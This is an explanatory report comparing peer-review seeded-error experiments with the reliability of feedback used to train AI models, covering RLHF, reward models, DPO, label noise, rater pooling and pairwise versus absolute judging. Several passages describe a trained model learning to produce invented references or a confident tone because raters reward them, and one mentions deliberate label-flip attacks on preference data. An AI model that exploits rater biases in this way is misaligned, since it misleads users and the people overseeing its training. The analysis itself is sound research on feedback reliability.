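# Why feedback on AI outputs may be more reliable than peer-review detection rates suggest

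## What peer-review detection rates measure, and the inference to AI feedback

In peer review, a journal editor asks specialists in the field for their opinion of a manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. Since the 1990s, researchers at a few medical journals have tested peer review by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers report. Reviewers typically report about a third of the major errors, or fewer.

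Developers of AI systems depend on a similar kind of judgement, called feedback. In this report, feedback means any judgement of a system's output that is used to train or evaluate the system, whether it comes from a person, a test or another model. Some people therefore read the peer-review results as a warning about AI. They reason that if specialists miss most of the serious faults in a paper, whoever judges AI outputs will miss most serious faults too, and the systems will learn from flawed feedback. How well this reasoning holds depends on what the experiments measured and how closely judging an AI output resembles reviewing a manuscript.

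### How human judgement enters AI training

A large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of documents. At that stage it can write fluently but has no particular tendency to answer a question well. Developers add that tendency afterwards, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

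The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a rater (a person or a model) picks the best one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a number. They adjust the reward model until the answer the rater chose tends to get the highest number. The first model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the first model towards the kinds of answer that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

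Nobody reads most of the answers written in that last stage. The raters' choices still govern them, because the reward model extends those choices, including the mistaken ones, to new cases. If raters regularly prefer a confident answer with an invented reference to a hesitant answer without one, the reward model will give high scores to answers with invented references, and the first model will write more of them.

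Some methods train the model directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. Raters sometimes give each output its own score or verdict (absolute grading) instead of choosing between two outputs (pairwise comparison). Another AI model can take the rater's place. For computer code and for mathematics written in a formal language, developers can use an executable verifier, a program such as a unit test suite or a proof checker that mechanically accepts or rejects an output.

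### Detection, precision, reliability and validity

A seeded error is one that a researcher plants to measure whether anyone finds it. The detection rate, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of the errors present that a checker finds. A false alarm is a reported error that is not there, and precision is the share of reported errors that are real. Suppose a manuscript contains nine serious errors and a reviewer reports five, of which three are among the nine and two are false alarms caused by misreading. The detection rate is three in nine, or 33%, and the precision is three in five, or 60%. A reviewer can raise the detection rate by objecting to everything, but this lowers precision, so neither figure means much without the other.

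Reliability is agreement between repeated or independent judgements, and validity is agreement with the truth. Two raters who always choose the longer answer will always agree, but their agreement is no evidence that the longer answers are correct. Even the reliability of peer review is poor. Smith (2006), who had edited the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, for thirteen years, wrote in *Peer review* that reviewers agree on whether a paper deserves publication only slightly more often than chance. When two reviewers give opposite verdicts on the same paper, at least one is wrong, so low reliability limits validity. Seeding papers with errors tests validity more directly, because the experimenter knows where the errors are.

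### The seeded-error experiments

In 1998, Baxt and colleagues ran one of the first large experiments of this kind. They put ten major and thirteen minor errors into a manuscript and sent it to 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors, and about 7% of them recommended accepting the manuscript.

In the same year, Godlee et al. reported a trial at the *BMJ*. They took a paper that the journal had accepted, introduced eight areas of weakness, and sent it to 420 reviewers from the journal's database. They mainly wanted to know whether reviewers do better when they do not know who wrote the paper, or when they must sign their reports, so they randomly assigned the reviewers to five groups with different combinations of these conditions. The fifth group received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know about the study.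 The team received 221 reports. Reviewers commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1, with no statistically significant difference between them.

Reviewers found two errors on average, but individual results varied widely. Martyn (2011), one of the three researchers on that trial, later retold it in *Peer review* as an imaginary conversation between an editor and Socrates. The editor admits that a few reviewers commented on four or five of the eight errors, more found one or two, and "quite a lot didn't detect any".

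*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) was the largest of the experiments and was also run at the *BMJ*. It tested whether training improved reviews. The researchers chose three published reports of randomised trials about ways of organising and managing clinical work, which they expected any medical reviewer to be able to follow. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and put nine major and five minor errors into each report. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, a little under half of those considered. Everybody reviewed the first paper as a baseline. One group then attended a full day of teaching, a second received a self-teaching package by post, and a control group got no training. The second paper followed two to three months after the training, and the third roughly six months after that.

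*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a further analysis of 607 of these reviewers. They found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). The slight rise is weak evidence of improvement, because reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who continued (2.11 against 2.67), so the later averages come from a somewhat better group. Reviewers found a smaller share of the minor errors, about one of the five, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022), a commentary on weaknesses in established journals.

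In all three papers, reviewers reported biased randomisation more often than any other error. This is a flaw in how a trial assigns people to groups, and it can make the groups differ before treatment begins. But Schroter and colleagues especially warned editors not to assume that reviewers will pick up errors related to a study's context.

Training had a small, short-lived effect. On the second paper, the trained groups found about one more major error than the control group. By the third paper the gap had narrowed, and after adjustment for each reviewer's starting point it was no longer statistically significant. A meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled this trial with three from the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, for a total of 616 reviewers, and found no effect of training on the quality of reports, although results varied a good deal between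 trials. Longer courses might do better. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course* studies a course of about 18 weeks for doctoral students in Berlin, but its main measure is editors' ratings of the students' reviews rather than the number of errors they found.

Studies of errors that nobody planted don't support the idea that reviewers catch a larger share than tests with planted errors suggest, even though planted errors might be unusually hard to find and reviewers might try less hard when they know a paper is a test. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* reports that 260 readers of one clinical trial report missed 95% of its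 39 discrepancies. Some of these were simple arithmetic errors. The trial report gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, where each patient is 0.5% of the group, and gave the change from 1546 to 1539 as a fall of 29.3.

### The inference to AI feedback

Someone who takes these results as a warning about AI would argue as follows. Journals choose reviewers for their knowledge of the subject and give them weeks to reply, and the reviewers still find about three major errors in ten. People who rate AI outputs often know less about the subject and spend less time on each item, so they will miss most of the serious errors. Raters will give an output whose errors they miss the same rating as a sound one, so the reward model won't penalize those errors and training won't remove them.

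Repeated training strengthens the argument. A paper goes to a reviewer once or twice, but a model in training produces millions of answers, and each round favours whatever the reward model scored well in the round before. Errors that raters notice become rarer, while errors they overlook stay as common as they were, or become more common if they make an answer look better. Raters therefore miss a growing share of the errors that remain. Teaching raters what to look for may do little to fix this, since a full day of teaching helped the *BMJ*'s reviewers find less than one additional major error out of nine, and the gain faded within months.

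This argument is a reasonable starting point, and its first premise is solid, but it is weak where it infers the quality of a reviewer's judgement from the detection rate. A reviewer who finds three of nine errors has a detection rate of 33%, but the editor has to decide whether to publish the paper, and three serious errors may well be enough to decide that.

### What the detection rates leave out

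In the training trial, Schroter and colleagues regarded rejection as the most appropriate recommendation because the doctored papers were so poor. We can compare the two kinds of score using their results for the second paper.

| Group | Major errors found, of nine | Detection rate | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.13 | 24% | 76% |
| Face-to-face training | 2.96 | 33% | 84% |
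| Self-taught | 3.14 | 35% | 92% |

The control group found under a quarter of the major errors, but three quarters of its members still gave the recommendation that the researchers thought was right. The recommendations, shown in the last column, are the closer parallel to AI feedback. A rater who chooses between two answers, or marks one as acceptable, makes an overall judgment, and ordinary RLHF doesn't require a complete list of the faults.

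There are two reasons to be cautious about that column. First, the trial included no papers without planted errors. Reviewers for a selective journal often recommend rejection, and nobody knows how many of these reviewers would have rejected the original versions too, so the 76% could reflect good judgement, a habit of recommending rejection, or both. Second, neither *BMJ* team reported false alarms. Counting them would have been difficult, because a published paper has faults of its own, and a complaint about something other than a planted error may be correct.

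The number of errors in a paper also affects whether a reviewer notices that something is wrong. If reviewers noticed each error independently with the baseline probability of 29%, only about 5% of them would miss every error in a paper with nine major errors, while 71% would miss the error in a paper with only one. A long AI answer with one false step is more like the paper with one error, so the chance that a reviewer notices a problem depends almost entirely on the detection rate for a single error.

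Even the 5% is probably too optimistic. If detections were independent, the number of errors found would vary between reviewers with a standard deviation of about 1.4, but Houghton gives the actual figure for the first paper as 1.9. The larger spread means that some reviewers looked hard, or knew what to look for, and caught several errors, while others caught hardly any. Few were close to the 29% average, which fits Martyn's account of the earlier trial.

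### Reviewers who stop early

A reviewer may also notice more problems than they report. Smith used the eight-error experiment in an opinion article to argue that peer review does not work. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care health sciences at Oxford, replied in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had reviewed the paper without knowing that it was part of an experiment. She recalled telling the journal that the paper had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable, listing three of the flaws, and offering to go through it more closely if the editors wanted fuller comments for the authors, which they never requested. She was sure that many others would have done the same, and thought Smith's conclusion was only one of those his data allowed.

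Schroter and colleagues similarly concede that some reviewers in the later trial may have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to condemn the paper. This is a serious defect in a measure of what reviewers can see. The experimenters counted the errors that each report mentioned, and a busy person writes a report to help an editor make a decision.

Early stopping can explain some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection could not have stopped because they had already decided to reject the paper. If early stopping were the main cause of the low counts, these reviewers should have reported the most errors, but they reported fewer than the reviewers who recommended rejection. Schroter and colleagues found that over 60% of the rejecting reviewers reported the biased randomisation, while the proportion among the others was below 40%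 for each of the three papers.

That gap could also exist because spotting the biased randomisation made people reject the paper, in which case it doesn't show that the rejecting reviewers were more careful in general. On either reading, more than 60% of the reviewers who would have accepted the paper, with or without revision, failed to report its most conspicuous flaw, and they had every reason to mention it if they had seen it. Greenhalgh's own case supports the same conclusion. If her three flaws were among the eight planted ones, her quick paragraph beat the average score of two, so many reviewers must have done worse than someone who had stopped on purpose.

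The average detection rate seems to combine two groups of reviewers. It understates the judgment of those who saw that the paper was bad and wrote down just enough to say so, but it is about right for those who missed what mattered. The inference to AI feedback holds only if the second group is large. Judging by recommendations, it was at most about a quarter of the control group on the second paper, and the proportion who did not reject the first paper was somewhat higher.

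### How the reviewers worked

Detection also depends on the reader's frame of mind. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a notice from the European Association of Science Editors, reports that Emerson and colleagues had 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals assess a trial report in two versions that differed only in whether the treatment worked or made no difference. Reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version, gave its identical methods lower marks, and were less likely to recommend publishing it. People evidently search harder for errors when they dislike a paper's conclusion. This makes it harder to treat the detection rate as a fixed human capacity, and it counts against AI feedback as much as for it, because people tend to read an agreeable answer to their own question leniently.

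The reviewers in the training trial also worked under poor conditions. They were unpaid and spent just under two hours on a paper on average, though this varied widely between individuals. All three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones. Martyn has his editor concede that in ordinary reviewing, too, hardly any reviewers are trained and very few journals pay them. AI developers can pay raters, give them detailed instructions, mix in items with known answers, and drop raters who do badly. But those raters will often know less about a specialised subject than a journal's reviewers do.

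Each reviewer in these experiments worked alone, and the averages are per person. An editor who gets three reports can use anything that any of the three reviewers noticed, though how much that adds depends on whether they tend to miss the same things. The reviewers also only read the text and didn't run anything. Smith says reviews in which somebody asks for the raw data, repeats the analyses and checks all the references are "vanishingly rare". When the *BMJ* did ask authors for raw data, once or twice, it found the work difficult, expensive and slow. A program that recomputes every subtraction will always find a wrong one, like the one in the trial report with 39 discrepancies, whereas a reader has to happen to notice it.

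Feedback on AI outputs differs from these conditions in five ways that could matter. Raters commonly compare two outputs, so they need only see which is worse. Several raters can judge the same output, which takes little effort compared with getting a second or third specialist review. Executable verifiers can test code and check formal proofs without relying on human attention. Many outputs are only a few paragraphs or a dozen lines of reasoning, so a rater can examine each step separately, which reviewers rarely do with a twenty-page manuscript. And a critique model, an AI model that describes the errors in an output, can point raters to faults they would have missed. But a critique model that resembles the model it checks may miss the same errors, and a rater who trusts it may then look less carefully than one who had no help.

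## Statistical theory: comparisons, pooled raters and noisy labels

Simple probability models can show how much a developer should gain from asking raters to compare outputs, assigning several raters to the same output, and collecting a very large number of judgements. They also show which assumptions these gains depend on. The raters in these models can be as fallible as the journal reviewers.

### Rater severity

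Raters who grade outputs one at a time differ in how strict they are. A common model splits a score into three parts:

score = quality − severity + noise

A score depends on the quality of the output, the severity of the rater, and noise. Severity lowers every score a rater gives by the same amount. Noise is whatever changes from one judgement to the next, such as a lapse of attention. We assume that severity and noise are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions.

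Suppose output A is one point better than output B, and severity and noise each have a standard deviation of one point. One rater grades A and a different rater grades B. The gap between the two scores is the true gap of 1 plus a random part from two severities and two noise terms. The variances of independent quantities add, so the random part has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. A scores higher unless the random part falls below −1, which is half a standard deviation below its average. This means A scores higher about 69% of the time.

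If one rater judges both outputs, the same severity is subtracted from both scores and cancels out of the gap. Only the two noise terms remain, so the gap has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. A then wins about 76% of the time, which reduces wrong verdicts from 31% to 24%.

Researchers on school examinations make the same argument. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, point out that an examiner's leniency affects absolute marks but not the choice of the better of two scripts. The gain comes from having the same person judge both. A rater's severity also cancels out when they mark two outputs out of ten, provided that the developer uses only the difference between the marks and the rater's standards don't drift in between.

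The size of the gain depends on how much raters differ in severity, and in the worked example they differ a lot. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) fits this kind of model to the 2014 review scores of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The variance was 1.28 for paper quality, 0.24 for reviewer severity, and 1.27 for reviewers' subjective opinions of particular papers. With those figures, and two papers one standard deviation apart in quality, a single reviewer scoring both would favour the better paper about 76% of the time, compared with 74% if a different reviewer scored each. The gain is small because most of the disagreement was about particular papers, and comparison doesn't cancel that.

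Rater severity may matter more for material other than papers. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), where people rated reviews, the variance of severity was about 0.45 times the variance of quality for most kinds of rater and 0.78 times for the papers' authors, compared with the NeurIPS figure of 0.19.

A choice between two outputs also loses information, because it doesn't record how much better one is than the other. Even so, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that, as judgements accumulate, the error in the estimated qualities shrinks at the same rate for comparisons as for scores, apart from constant factors. Which method is better then depends on the noise in a single judgement, and the experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) often found significantly more noise in scores.

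Scores still have one theoretical advantage over rankings. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that some methods that use scores do better than any method that uses only rankings, even if every rater distorts the scale arbitrarily. This is clearest when each rater judges a single item, because a ranking of one item contains no information.

### The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a model of comparisons in 1927. In its simplest version, the probability that A beats B is

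P = Φ((quality of A − quality of B) / s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise in the comparison, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. The 76% in the worked example is Φ(1/1.41).

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a similar model in 1952, with a slightly different curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The r values are again qualities, on a scale that already accounts for the noise (the e in the formula is the constant 2.718...). A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Gaps add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time. We can therefore use many wins and losses to estimate the size of a difference in quality, even though no rater stated it.

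Reward models are commonly trained with the Bradley-Terry formula. Their scores are the r values, and training adjusts them to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula without a separate reward model. Both methods assume that each output has a single level of quality, which all raters perceive with some noise. If half the raters want brevity and half want detail, the fitted score is a compromise that may suit neither group.

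### Flaws that both outputs share

In these formulas, P depends only on the difference between the two outputs' qualities, so lowering both by the same amount doesn't change it. Suppose A and B have qualities of 2 and 1, and adding the same invented reference to both makes each three points worse. Their qualities are now −1 and −2, but the gap is still 1, so A still wins 76% of the time. A rater may notice the invented reference and be appalled by it, but the recorded choice is the same as before.

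Training has the same gap. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) note in *Provably Robust DPO* that two reward functions lead to the same preferences, and to the same best model, if they differ by an amount that depends only on the request. A flaw that appears in every answer to a request changes the reward by such an amount.

Comparing answers can reveal a flaw when some of them lack it. If a share f of answers have the flaw, and the two answers in a pair are independent draws, exactly one of them has it in 2f(1 − f) of pairs. That is half the pairs when f is 50%, 18% when f is 90%, and 2% when f is 99%. Comparisons therefore carry the least information about the errors a model makes most consistently. A journal reviewer who judges a single manuscript doesn't have this problem, because they can reject it however bad the other submissions are.

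### Combining what several reviewers find

Suppose five reviewers read the same paper, and each independently has the *BMJ* reviewers' 29% chance of noticing any given error. The probability that all five miss it is 0.71 to the fifth power, or 18%. If the editor combines their reports, the detection rate is 82%.

That figure depends on every error being equally easy to find. Suppose instead that no reviewer has the knowledge or data to find half the errors, and that each reviewer finds 58% of the rest. Each reviewer still finds 29% of all errors on average. Five reviewers together find nearly all the errors that can be found, so their combined rate is 49%, and adding more reviewers cannot raise it above 50%.

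Pooling reviewers' objections also increases false alarms. If each of five reviewers independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound passage, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

| Reviewers | Errors found, all equally visible | Errors found, half invisible | Sound passages that draw an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 41% | 10% |
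| 3 | 64% | 46% | 14% |
| 5 | 82% | 49% | 23% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 40% |

Researchers can't use the average for single reviewers to distinguish between the two middle columns. They also need to know how often reviewers find the same errors. The *BMJ* results suggest that the "all equally visible" column is too optimistic for medical papers, because reviewers reported biased randomisation far more often than other errors. Differences between reviewers matter less. If some are careful and some are careless, but an editor picks them at random, five of them still find 82% of equally visible errors on average, though some panels may do much better than others.

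Pooling reports from several reviewers can lower precision because false alarms accumulate. In a hypothetical text of 100 passages, ten contain an error, and all the errors are equally visible. One reviewer reports about three real errors and between four and five false ones, a precision of 39%. Five reviewers together report about eight real errors and twenty false ones, and precision drops to 29%. Someone then has to check about 28 reports, which is worthwhile if checking a report is much easier than finding an error.

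The editor could instead accept only complaints that at least three of the five reviewers make. False alarms almost disappear, and precision rises to about 94%, but the detection rate falls to 15%, about half of a single reviewer's rate. Under this rule, overlooking an error counts as a vote that it isn't there, and because most reviewers overlook most errors, they outvote the few who found them. The rule is less harmful if half the errors are invisible and each reviewer finds 58% of the others. A majority then reports 32% of all errors, slightly more than one reviewer does, because each reviewer is more likely than not to find a visible error.

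### Voting on a verdict

Votes work better when every rater must answer the same two-option question, such as which of two outputs is better. The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. Suppose that each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that voters' errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right then rises towards 100% as the number of voters increases, provided that number is always odd. If p is below one half, the majority's probability of being right falls towards zero.

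A rater who picks the better output 76% of the time satisfies the condition on p. If the raters' errors are independent, the majority vote is right 85% of the time with three such raters, 91% with five, and 96% with nine. So five people can choose well between two answers even if their majority vote is a poor way to decide whether a particular error exists.

Independence is the doubtful assumption, because raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes when they read the same text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls such influences common causes, which include shared evidence, concepts, methods and surroundings. An answer with a plausible but false explanation will tend to mislead all its raters.

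The encyclopedia entry also sets out a newer theorem that allows for this. It separates easy cases, which most voters get right, from misleading ones, which most get wrong. If voters are independent once the kind of case is fixed, and easy cases outweigh misleading ones in a precisely defined sense, larger groups are still more accurate. But their accuracy approaches a limit equal to the share of easy cases plus half the share of cases that are neither easy nor misleading.

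For example, suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on the four in five pairs that are easy, but only 10% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. A single rater is then right 74% of the time overall. Five independent raters with 74% accuracy on every pair would be right 89% of the time by majority vote, but these five are right only 79% of the time. No panel of any size can exceed 80%, because adding raters doesn't fix the votes on misleading pairs, just as pooling findings doesn't catch invisible errors.

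### The effective number of raters

Statisticians summarise shared error by asking how many independent raters would give the same precision as the actual panel. Score each judgement 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, let p now stand for the probability of an error, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two raters. Each score has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair of scores has a covariance of r × p(1 − p). As the short derivation in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows, the average of n such scores has a variance of

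p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m independent raters the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five raters count as five independent raters when r = 0, but as only 2.5 when r = 0.25. At r = 0.25, ten raters count as about 3.1, and no panel can count as more than 4, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that their total precision can have a low upper limit. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

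The effective number is most useful for judging how certain a result is. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, ten judges voted on 100 pairs of answers. Treating the 1,000 votes as separate observations put the preferred answers ahead by 2.03 standard errors, just enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Treating each pair as one observation reduced the lead to 1.52 standard errors, which is not enough.

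It is less useful for predicting whether a majority will be right. In the example with misleading pairs, the correlation is 0.53, so the five raters count as 1.6 independent raters, but that figure alone isn't enough to calculate the 79%. Hossain and colleagues give the same warning. They also found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions get worse.

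The correlation also has to be between raters' errors. Two excellent raters will agree on nearly everything because they are both right, so mixing correct and incorrect answers would make an accurate rater look redundant. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore computes the correlation separately for each group.

### Labels that flip at random

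In training, developers can do without several raters per pair if they have many pairs. Call the recorded choice for one pair a label. Suppose that a careful rater would prefer A to B with probability P, but that each label flips with probability e, perhaps because somebody clicked the wrong button. A recorded win for A is then either a real win that did not flip or a real loss that did:

observed preference = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

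If P is 76% and e is 20%, the observed preference is about 66%, so A is still ahead but by less. A stays ahead in every such pair as long as e is below one half, because 1 − 2e is then positive and a larger P always gives a larger observed preference. When e is exactly one half, the observed preference is 50% for every pair and the labels contain no information, and when e is above one half, the order reverses.

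A developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many noisy labels as clean ones to see a preference equally clearly. Flipping multiplies the preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e, while sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. In the example, A's lead over 50% shrinks from 26 points to just under 16. Putting the lead two standard errors above zero would take about 15 clean labels or about 41 noisy ones.

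| Share of labels that flip | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real labelling noise between 5% and 20%, a range in which its effect is modest. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the same factor applies to training a language model with a corrected form of DPO. They proved this only for a simplified class of models, assuming that the developer knows the flip rate and that the training answers are varied enough.

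The correction is needed because ordinary training treats the shrunken preferences as the true ones. When the flip rate e is 20%, a 99% preference looks like 79%, so the fitted reward gap is far too small. Chowdhury and colleagues' method computes the usual training penalty for the recorded choice and for its opposite. It multiplies the first by 1 − e and the second by e, subtracts the second product from the first, and divides by 1 − 2e. Averaged over random flips, the result equals the penalty that clean labels would have given.

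They tested this by training a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 pairs with a flip rate of 40%. A separate sentiment classifier had determined the true preferences, and it also scored the new reviews. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and the corrected version averaged 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. Tone is unusually easy to learn, though. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports tests on safety data with up to 30% of labels flipped. Every method got worse as the flip rate rose, including those designed to resist noise.

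Averaging also needs enough similar cases. Most pairs get one label, so the reward model can overcome a mistaken label only if it learns the correct preference from similar pairs. A rare kind of error may appear in too few pairs for that.

### Systematic error and single verdicts

Real raters make systematic errors as well as random ones. Suppose they overrate confident answers. Answer A is again one point better than B, but B's confident tone makes it seem 1.5 points better than it is. B now appears half a point better than A, and with the same noise as before, A wins only 36% of comparisons. Collecting more labels will make the estimate of that 36% more precise, and the trained model will learn to sound confident.

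In the formula, these labels have a flip rate e of about 77%. The overall flip rate can hide this. If one pair in ten is of this kind and the rest flip 10% of the time, the average is only about 17%, but the reward model will still learn the wrong preference about confident answers. So e has to be below one half for each kind of pair the reward model can distinguish. Deliberate tampering is worse, because an attacker can choose the most damaging labels to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) derives limits on the harm from a fixed number of such flips, but its defences don't remove all of the bias.

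A journal, by contrast, has to decide about each paper, so a random mistake does as much damage as a systematic one. If it reaches the wrong verdict 24% of the time, its correct decisions on other papers don't help the ones it misjudged. A developer whose labels are wrong at random 24% of the time can get the same result as with clean labels by collecting about 3.7 times as many. But a developer who relies on a rater to spot one dangerous output during a safety evaluation needs that verdict to be right, just as a journal does.

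## Studies of pairwise comparison against absolute grading

Experiments can test whether people and AI models judge better by comparing than by absolute grading, as the probability models predict. Some use material with known answers, so researchers can count mistakes. Others only measure how often judges agree, which is weaker evidence.

### Comparing and scoring when the answer is known

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 100 participants either to score items or to compare them in pairs. In one task, some participants estimated the distance between two American cities, while others saw two pairs of cities and chose the pair that was further apart. Five of the seven tasks had known answers.

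To compare the two groups, the researchers turned each participant's scores into choices. If someone said that one circle filled 30% of its box and the next filled 40%, that counted as choosing the second circle. A tie counted as half an error.

| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
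| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing was more accurate and faster than scoring on all five tasks. Rater severity can't explain the difference, because each pair of scores that was converted into a choice came from the same person. The researchers suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each one first.

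The spelling task is the closest to reviewing, since participants had to find errors in a text, but comparison helped much less than it did with distances. People asked to choose the paragraph with more mistakes were wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Seeing a second paragraph doesn't make it easier to spot a misspelled word in the first. The people who compared paragraphs also spent about a quarter as long as those who counted mistakes, so some may have only skimmed the text.

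For three of the tasks, the researchers also pooled five people's answers to estimate the true quantities. Comparisons had about half the squared error of scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330). Scores had slightly less error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), although comparisons still put the paragraphs in a better order.

The two methods may also measure different things when there is no right answer. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) re-examined data from six such experiments. It found stronger evidence that direct choices differed from choices inferred from scores when the task was more subjective, such as rating advertising taglines.

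### Agreement among translators, examiners and RLHF raters

Professional translators judge translations more consistently when they see two together. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had translators judge machine translations in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two side by side, or choosing the better of two. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways, and the researchers paired systems of similar quality, which makes agreement harder.

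The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For English to German, alpha was 0.23 when translators marked errors in one translation at a time and 0.36 when they marked two side by side. For Chinese to English, alpha rose only from 0.22 to 0.25. Choosing the better translation without marking errors gave 0.24 for both language pairs, so comparison added little agreement unless the translators also looked for specific errors.

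Side-by-side marking had a larger effect on errors that appeared in both translations. For Chinese to English, translators marked these errors consistently 27% of the time when they saw one translation at a time and 67% of the time when they saw both. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Some of the improvement carried over to translations that the translators never saw together. But the researchers had no list of the true errors, so they could show that translators applied their standards more consistently, but not whether those standards were right.

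Schools have long used comparative judgement, in which examiners look at two pupils' scripts at a time and choose the better one. Software then uses the choices to place the scripts on a scale, with a model like Thurstone's or Bradley and Terry's. Several trials, including Whitehouse and Pollitt's trial with geography essays, reported reliability coefficients above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. The coefficient estimates what share of the spread in the scripts' estimated quality is real rather than estimation error.

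Critics argue that adaptive pairing inflates this coefficient. To save effort, the software pairs scripts that have similar results so far. Suppose the examiners choose by tossing coins. Some scripts will win their first few contests by luck, and the software will then pair them with other lucky winners. They will win about half of these later contests, which looks like evidence that they are as good as other highly rated scripts. Against random opponents, winning only half would have pulled their ratings back towards the middle. The false spread in ratings therefore persists, and the coefficient includes much of it as real variation between scripts. In *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015), Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, simulated examiners who chose at random and still obtained high coefficients.

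Early RLHF projects reported a simpler figure, the share of pairs on which two people chose the same output. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), which trained a model to summarise online posts, raters agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported about 73% agreement among the raters who produced the training data and 77% among other raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) found only about 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers.

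We can roughly translate agreement into accuracy. If one output in each pair is truly better, and two raters are each right with probability p and make independent mistakes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 73% then implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time, and agreement of 63% about 76%. If raters tend to make the same mistakes, their true accuracy is lower. But some disagreements are differences of taste, and neither rater is wrong.

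### How irrelevant features sway model judges

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges. *Who can we trust?* (2026) says recent research tends to find that these judges' pairwise comparisons are more stable than their absolute scores and closer to human judgement. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also says comparisons are closer to human judgement, but it lists several drawbacks. Model judges may favour an output because of its position in the pair, and comparison makes both human and model judges more susceptible to superficial traits such as length and tone.

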